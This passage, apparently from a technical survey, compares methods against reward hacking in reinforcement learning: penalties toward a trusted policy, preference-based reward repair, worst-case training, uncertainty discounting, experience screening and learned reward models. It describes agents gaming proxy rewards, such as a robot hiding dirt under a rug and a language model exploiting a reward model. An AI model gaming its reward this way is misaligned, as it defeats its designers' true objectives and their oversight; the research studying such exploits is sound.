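Osei also proves an exact rule for this grid. Every piece of dirt that disappears from the sensor has been delivered, hidden or carried to the end of the episode, so the total gain on the sensor equals the number of pieces delivered plus the number hidden or still carried. If the software could cap the number hidden or still carried at $K$, deliveries would fall short of the sensor gain by at most $K$. The rule holds for every episode, which is a stronger guarantee than most remedies offer.

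But the same rule requires the designer to know the cost. Subtracting that cost once from the sensor gain gives the number of deliveries, which is the true objective, so anyone able to measure the cost could have written the correct reward directly. This is difficult on a real robot because the sensor can't detect what is under the rug.

Besides the penalty, the constrained robot also had longer training, 800 episodes instead of 500, and half of every training batch came from demonstrations of honest delivery. In an earlier version, the software gradually overwrote those demonstrations, and the robot's deliveries fell back towards the original level. This suggests the penalty alone would not have been enough. The paper says the final policy never abandoned dirt, but it also reports a remaining cost of 1 with nothing hidden, which means the robot ended the episode still carrying a piece. The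 experiment used one layout and a deep Q-network, so it is weak evidence about PPO.

### Staying near a trusted policy

A designer who can't describe the exploit may still have a policy that behaves acceptably, such as an old controller or one trained to imitate people. Training can then subtract a penalty from the reward when the new policy moves away from that one. Laidlaw and colleagues compared two ways of measuring the distance between the two policies.

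One way is to compare action probabilities. In each state that the new policy reaches, the software computes the KL divergence between the two policies' action distributions, and training maximises

$$J(\pi, \tilde{R}) - \beta\,\mathbb{E}_\pi\big[\text{KL}\big(\pi(\cdot \mid s)\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(\cdot \mid s)\big)\big]$$

where $\beta$ sets the strength of the penalty. Developers of language models commonly use this form. The alternative compares where the policies go. Let $f_\pi(s,a)$ be the share of its time, with later steps discounted, that policy $\pi$ spends in state $s$ taking action $a$. The objective is then

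$$J(\pi, \tilde{R}) - \beta\sqrt{\chi^2(f_\pi \,\|\, f_{\text{ref}})}, \qquad \chi^2 = \mathbb{E}_{f_\pi}\left[\frac{f_\pi(s,a)}{f_{\text{ref}}(s,a)} - 1\right]$$

A policy can keep its action probabilities close to those of a trusted policy and still reach very different states over a long episode, because small changes in action accumulate. If the trusted policy moves a robot left or right with probability 0.5 each, and a new policy moves it right with probability 0.55, the KL divergence in each state is only 0.005. After 1,000 steps, though, the new policy leaves the robot about 100 steps to the right of its start on average, more than three standard deviations from the trusted policy's average. Laidlaw and colleagues found the same effect in a version of an insulin-dosing task where the proxy rewards cheap treatment and the true goal is the patient's health. A policy that gave slightly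 less insulin each time stayed close to the trusted one in its action probabilities, but the patient's glucose drifted far outside the healthy range.

Using $\chi^2$ rather than KL divergence also matters, because exploits tend to involve states the trusted policy rarely visits, and $\chi^2$ grows much more when the new policy visits those states more often. If the new policy spends 1% of its time in a state where the trusted policy spends 0.01%, that state adds about 0.05 to the KL divergence and about 1 to $\chi^2$.

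PPO can't compute visit shares directly, so a separate network learns to distinguish the trusted policy's states and actions from the current policy's. Its output estimates the ratio between the two policies' visit shares. Training alternates between updating this network and running PPO on the proxy reward minus a penalty that rises with the estimated ratio.

The table gives the median true reward over five runs. In the tomato grid, a robot should water tomatoes, but it also gets proxy reward for standing at a sprinkler from which every tomato looks watered.

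| | Traffic (thousands) | Pandemic | Insulin (thousands) | Tomato grid |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trusted policy | −2.28 | −12.26 | −72.6 | 5.86 |
| Proxy with no penalty | −57.38 | −29.57 | −599.0 | 2.35 |
| KL penalty on action probabilities | −1.33 | −12.20 | −73.4 | 6.33 |
| χ² penalty on states visited | −2.18 | −10.68 | −54.7 | 9.07 |
| χ² penalty on states and actions | −1.15 | −11.17 | −47.6 | 9.17 |
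| Trained on the true reward | −0.93 | −2.65 | −43.4 | 8.54 |

Every penalty prevented the disaster in the second row. The penalty on action probabilities did no better than the trusted policy on the insulin task and only slightly better on the pandemic task. Penalising distance from the trusted policy's visits to states and actions closed most of the gap to true-reward training in the traffic and insulin tasks, but only about a tenth of it in the pandemic task. Measuring visits to states alone worked poorly in traffic, so the designer also has to choose whether the distance should include actions.

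These are best-case figures because the researchers chose each penalty's strength using the true reward, and a designer who could measure the true reward would have less need for the penalty.

#### Why clipping doesn't do this job

PPO's clipping also keeps the policy near an earlier one, but that earlier policy is the one that collected the latest batch, so it changes with every update. Suppose an exploit starts with a probability of 0.001 and each update raises it by 20%, the most that clipping is meant to allow. After 37 updates the probability is 0.85, although no single update exceeded the limit. A penalty for distance from a fixed policy would have grown with each of those updates.

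Singha ran TRPO, which also limits the size of each update, in the grid with the traps. TRPO visited the traps slightly more often than the deep Q-network did.

#### When the penalty blocks real progress

A penalty on distance from the trusted policy applies to good changes as well as bad ones. Suppose the trusted policy earns a proxy return of 10, a truly better policy earns 20 at a distance of 2, and an exploit earns 50 at a distance of 4. The better policy beats the trusted one only if $\beta$ is below 5, and beats the exploit only if $\beta$ is above 15, so no setting does both. If the exploit were at a distance of 10 instead, any $\beta$ between 3.75 and 5 would work. The method therefore works only when exploits gain less proxy return over the trusted policy, per unit of distance, than real improvements do.

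Opryshko, Jain and Gilitschenski (2026), in *Modification-Considering Value Learning for Reward Hacking Mitigation in RL*, checked how often a workable $\beta$ exists. In four gridworlds, they trained a safe policy, an exploiting policy and a policy that learned from the true reward, with ten seeds each, and calculated whether any $\beta$ would rank the true-reward policy first. No seed had a workable $\beta$ in a game where a switch makes harmful rocks look valuable, and at most 30% did in tomato watering. The share ranged from 0% to 60% in the third game and from 40% to 100% in the fourth, depending on the distance measure and on how they turned Q-values into action probabilities.

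The researchers were testing a rival to their own method, and they compared only three fixed policies without training any under the visit penalty. An intermediate policy might have scored highest and behaved well. The penalty did succeed in the tomato grid in the PPO experiments above, where the trusted policy already watered some of the tomatoes. Both results are plausible, and the choice of trusted policy probably explains part of the difference.

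### Repairing the reward from people's preferences

Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues keep the hand-written reward and train a neural network $g$ to correct it, so that the policy learns from $\tilde{R} + g$. Each round begins by training a policy with the current reward. A person then compares its episodes with episodes from a reference policy and picks the better one of each pair. The network adjusts $g$ until the corrected returns $G_1$ and $G_2$ of the two episodes agree with those choices, using the usual model of preferences:

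$$P(\text{episode 1 preferred}) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(G_1 - G_2)}}$$

If the formula gives 30 to an episode with a blocked ramp and 25 to one with normal merging, the model predicts a 0.7% chance that a person prefers merging. Raising that to 95% requires changing the difference between the scores by about 8 points. $g$ could do this by raising the merging episode's score or lowering the blocked one's, and the data don't determine which.

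Two extra terms in the loss resolve this. One keeps $g$ near zero on pairs that the original formula ranked correctly. The other keeps it near zero on the preferred episode of each pair that the formula ranked wrongly, so most of the correction applies to the behaviour people rejected. This assumes that designers usually err by rewarding something too much. Both terms fade over the rounds in case a particular formula rewards something too little.

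The researchers tested this on the same four tasks as in the table above, with three seeds. After two rounds of repair, the policies did better than every alternative, including the visit penalty and learning a whole reward from preferences, on three tasks and matched the best alternative on traffic. They also outperformed the reference policy on every task. The method still matched or beat the alternatives even when the reference policy was randomly initialised. This is its main advantage over a distance penalty, which can hold a policy close to a poor reference. When the researchers replaced their loss with the standard one, training became less stable and the results got worse.

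All the preferences in these tests were simulated from the true reward. An insulin episode has 5,760 five-minute steps, so a real judge would have to compare two 20-day blood sugar records. The researchers prove that the policy does at least as well as the reference once it stops changing, but the proof assumes noise-free judgements, and the simulated ones had noise. Longer PPO training on the repaired rewards did no harm in the traffic and pandemic tests, but in the insulin test the true reward eventually fell.

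### Training against the worst plausible reward

Liu and colleagues build on the correlation definition of reward hacking. Their method requires the designer to supply a trusted policy and the correlation $r$ between proxy and true reward under that policy. Many possible true rewards fit a given $r$, and the method uses PPO to train a policy that does as well as possible under the worst of them.

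The worst case has an exact formula. Measure rewards in standard deviations under the trusted policy, and let $g$ now stand for how much more proxy reward than the trusted policy the new one earns on average. The gain in true reward is then at least

$$r\,g - \sqrt{1 - r^2}\,\sqrt{\chi^2 - g^2}$$

With $r = 0.8$, a policy that gains 0.4 on the proxy at a $\chi^2$ distance of 0.25 has a true gain of at least 0.14. Laidlaw and colleagues had proved a similar but looser bound, which gives 0.125 here. With the same proxy gain at a distance of 1, the true reward could fall by 0.23. An exploit that gains 3 on the proxy at a distance of 100 could lose 3.3. The formula therefore again supports penalizing changes in how often the policy visits each state, with a strength that depends on $r$. If the policy visits states that the trusted policy never visits, the possible loss has no limit.

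Policies trained this way stayed competitive on true reward and had the best worst-case returns in the tests, which is unsurprising because they were trained on worst-case return. Another finding may be more useful to a designer who prefers the plain visit penalty. In the original version of that penalty, the network that estimates visit ratios had received too few updates, and the policy still entered some states that the trusted policy never visits. Training that network for longer reduced these visits and improved the worst-case return without changing the objective.

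The method's weak point is $r$, which nobody can measure without the true reward. Liu and colleagues tried several values and kept the one with the best worst-case return, which was 0.3 for traffic and 0.9 for insulin. This selects the value under which the policy looks safest, which isn't evidence that the value is correct. Worst-case training can also make a policy too cautious. To reduce this, a second version limits the possible true rewards to weighted sums of features the designer lists. It did best when the list was right, but did worse when the researchers scored it with features it had not seen in training. This matters because a designer who forgot political cost in the reward may well forget it in the list.

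These three groups used nearly the same tasks, namely Pan's traffic, pandemic and insulin simulators and the tomato grid. Two of the papers added a language-model task. Their agreement is therefore weaker evidence than agreement across separate sets of tasks would be, and none of them tested a walking robot with a 20-term reward.

### Discounting rewards that look uncertain

Singha uses disagreement as a warning. Five Q-value estimators predict the return of each action, and three annotators rate its reward. With the paper's settings, the agent ranks actions by

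$$\frac{\bar{Q}(s,a)}{1 + \sigma_m(s,a) + \sigma_h(s,a)}$$

where $\bar{Q}$ is the average prediction, $\sigma_m$ is the spread among the estimators and $\sigma_h$ the spread among the annotators. An action worth 6 with both spreads at 1 counts as only 2.

In the ten-by-ten grid, trap visits over the last 100 episodes fell from about 4,290 with a deep Q-network to 274, a reduction of 93.6%. (Another comparison in the same paper, for the same grid size and number of episodes, gives 141 and 10.) Avoiding the traps did not mean completing the task. In the six-by-six grid, the true return rose from −19.8 to −4.0, the return an agent would get by using all 40 steps, at a penalty of 0.1 each, without reaching the goal.

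The annotators were simulated, and one was five times as noisy at the traps as elsewhere, so their disagreement marked the places the agent was supposed to avoid. Without the annotators, trap visits in the small grid were still below the baseline, at 4 against 16, so disagreement among the estimators does provide some information. But estimators trained on the same faulty reward will agree about an exploit once they have enough data on it, and nothing about the CoastRunners targets was uncertain.

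Penalties in a hand-written reward can also make the method favor uncertain actions, because dividing a negative value by a larger number brings it closer to zero. An uncertain action worth −6, divided by 3, becomes −2 and beats a certain action worth −3. The paper proves the method's main properties only for nonnegative values. The method is built on Q-learning. In the simulated-robot tests, it ran within an actor-critic method, and PPO appears only as a baseline.

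### Screening experiences before learning from them

Opryshko and colleagues intervene earlier, when a new experience arrives. Their method, MCVL, works with algorithms such as DDQN and TD3, which store experiences and learn from them repeatedly. PPO discards each batch after use, so MCVL would need redesigning to work with it.

When a reward differs clearly from what a learned reward model predicted, the software makes two copies of the agent and trains them for the same number of steps, one with the new experience and one without. It then estimates each copy's return using the agent's reward and value predictions from before this training. If the copy trained with the new experience scores lower, the software discards the experience and restarts the episode.

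In one test, the agent is supposed to push a box upwards, but pressing a certain cell earns it 5 points and leads it to push the box down. The predictions favour pushing up because they come from a version of the game without that cell. The copy of the agent that learns about the 5 points pushes down, so it scores worse and the agent never stores the experience. Across four gridworlds and three simulated robots, with ten seeds each, the agents performed about as well as agents trained on the true reward. Training on the robots took between 1.8 and 4.2 times as long.

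A variant that replaced the reward of each rejected experience with a large penalty worked less well. The penalised experiences stayed in the store, so both copies learned to avoid the exploit, and comparing them no longer revealed it. Checking the policy after every learning step also failed, because the value predictions already favoured the exploit by the time the policy changed.

Without early data, MCVL agents exploited the reward as much as ordinary agents did. For the gridworlds, Opryshko and colleagues obtained this data by building safe versions with the exploit removed, which requires knowing the exploit. For the robots, random behaviour was enough because it rarely triggered the false rewards. In tomato watering, the check also needed a simulator that recorded which tomatoes were actually wet. The researchers acknowledge that MCVL would miss a fault like the one in CoastRunners.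 The early data there would already contain the points for hitting targets, and the reward model would learn to reward them. The method is better suited to false rewards that an agent discovers late, such as those from a failing sensor, than to a shaping term that gives too much reward from the first episode.

### Replacing the hand-written reward

A designer can also replace the formula with a reward model trained on human comparisons, which removes the need to choose weights. This is the usual approach when the goal is a matter of judgement, such as the quality of a written answer. It introduces a new error, because the reward model is reliable only for the kind of behaviour people compared, and PPO moves the policy away from that behaviour.

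Laidlaw and colleagues measured this with a small reward model as the proxy and a larger, more robust one as the true reward. The language model began with a true score of 16.37, and training on the small model without a penalty lowered it to 9.16. The score reached 16.81 with a KL penalty towards the starting model and 16.94 with a $\chi^2$ penalty. For a chatbot whose whole answer counts as one action, penalties on actions and on visits are the same. The researchers didn't train on the larger model because they had found that a policy could exploit it too, so a learned reward still needs one of the remedies above. Liu and colleagues found that an ensemble of reward models improved the true score only slightly over the starting policy.

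Collecting new comparisons as the policy changes keeps the reward model up to date, but it can make training unstable. When Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues learned rewards from scratch this way, performance often swung up and down or declined as more preferences came in, because a small change in the reward could produce a very different policy. With PPO, each refit of the reward model also leaves the value model predicting returns under the previous reward. People can misjudge behaviour too. A judge who sees only the final state of the room would prefer the robot that hid the dirt to one that left some of it in view.

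Having a language model write the reward formula saves labour and produces a formula that a person can read. A language model wrote the eight button-pressing rewards in the first section, and their results varied widely. A machine-written formula can have any of the faults of a hand-written one, and the model writes it without having observed the robot's movements. Designers usually generate many formulas and keep the one whose policy does best on a separate success measure, but this tends to overestimate the chosen policy's success rate. If eight policies all had a true success rate of 50% and the designer tested each on 30 episodes, the best would appear to succeed about 63% of the time. Retesting the chosen policy on new episodes corrects the estimate.

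That selection can also exploit flaws in the success measure. If the measure counts a button as pressed whenever the arm touches it, the search will favour formulas that produce touching. A language model that reads the results and rewrites the formula uses the same trial and error as the people in Booth's study, with the same risk of overfitting the reward to one algorithm.
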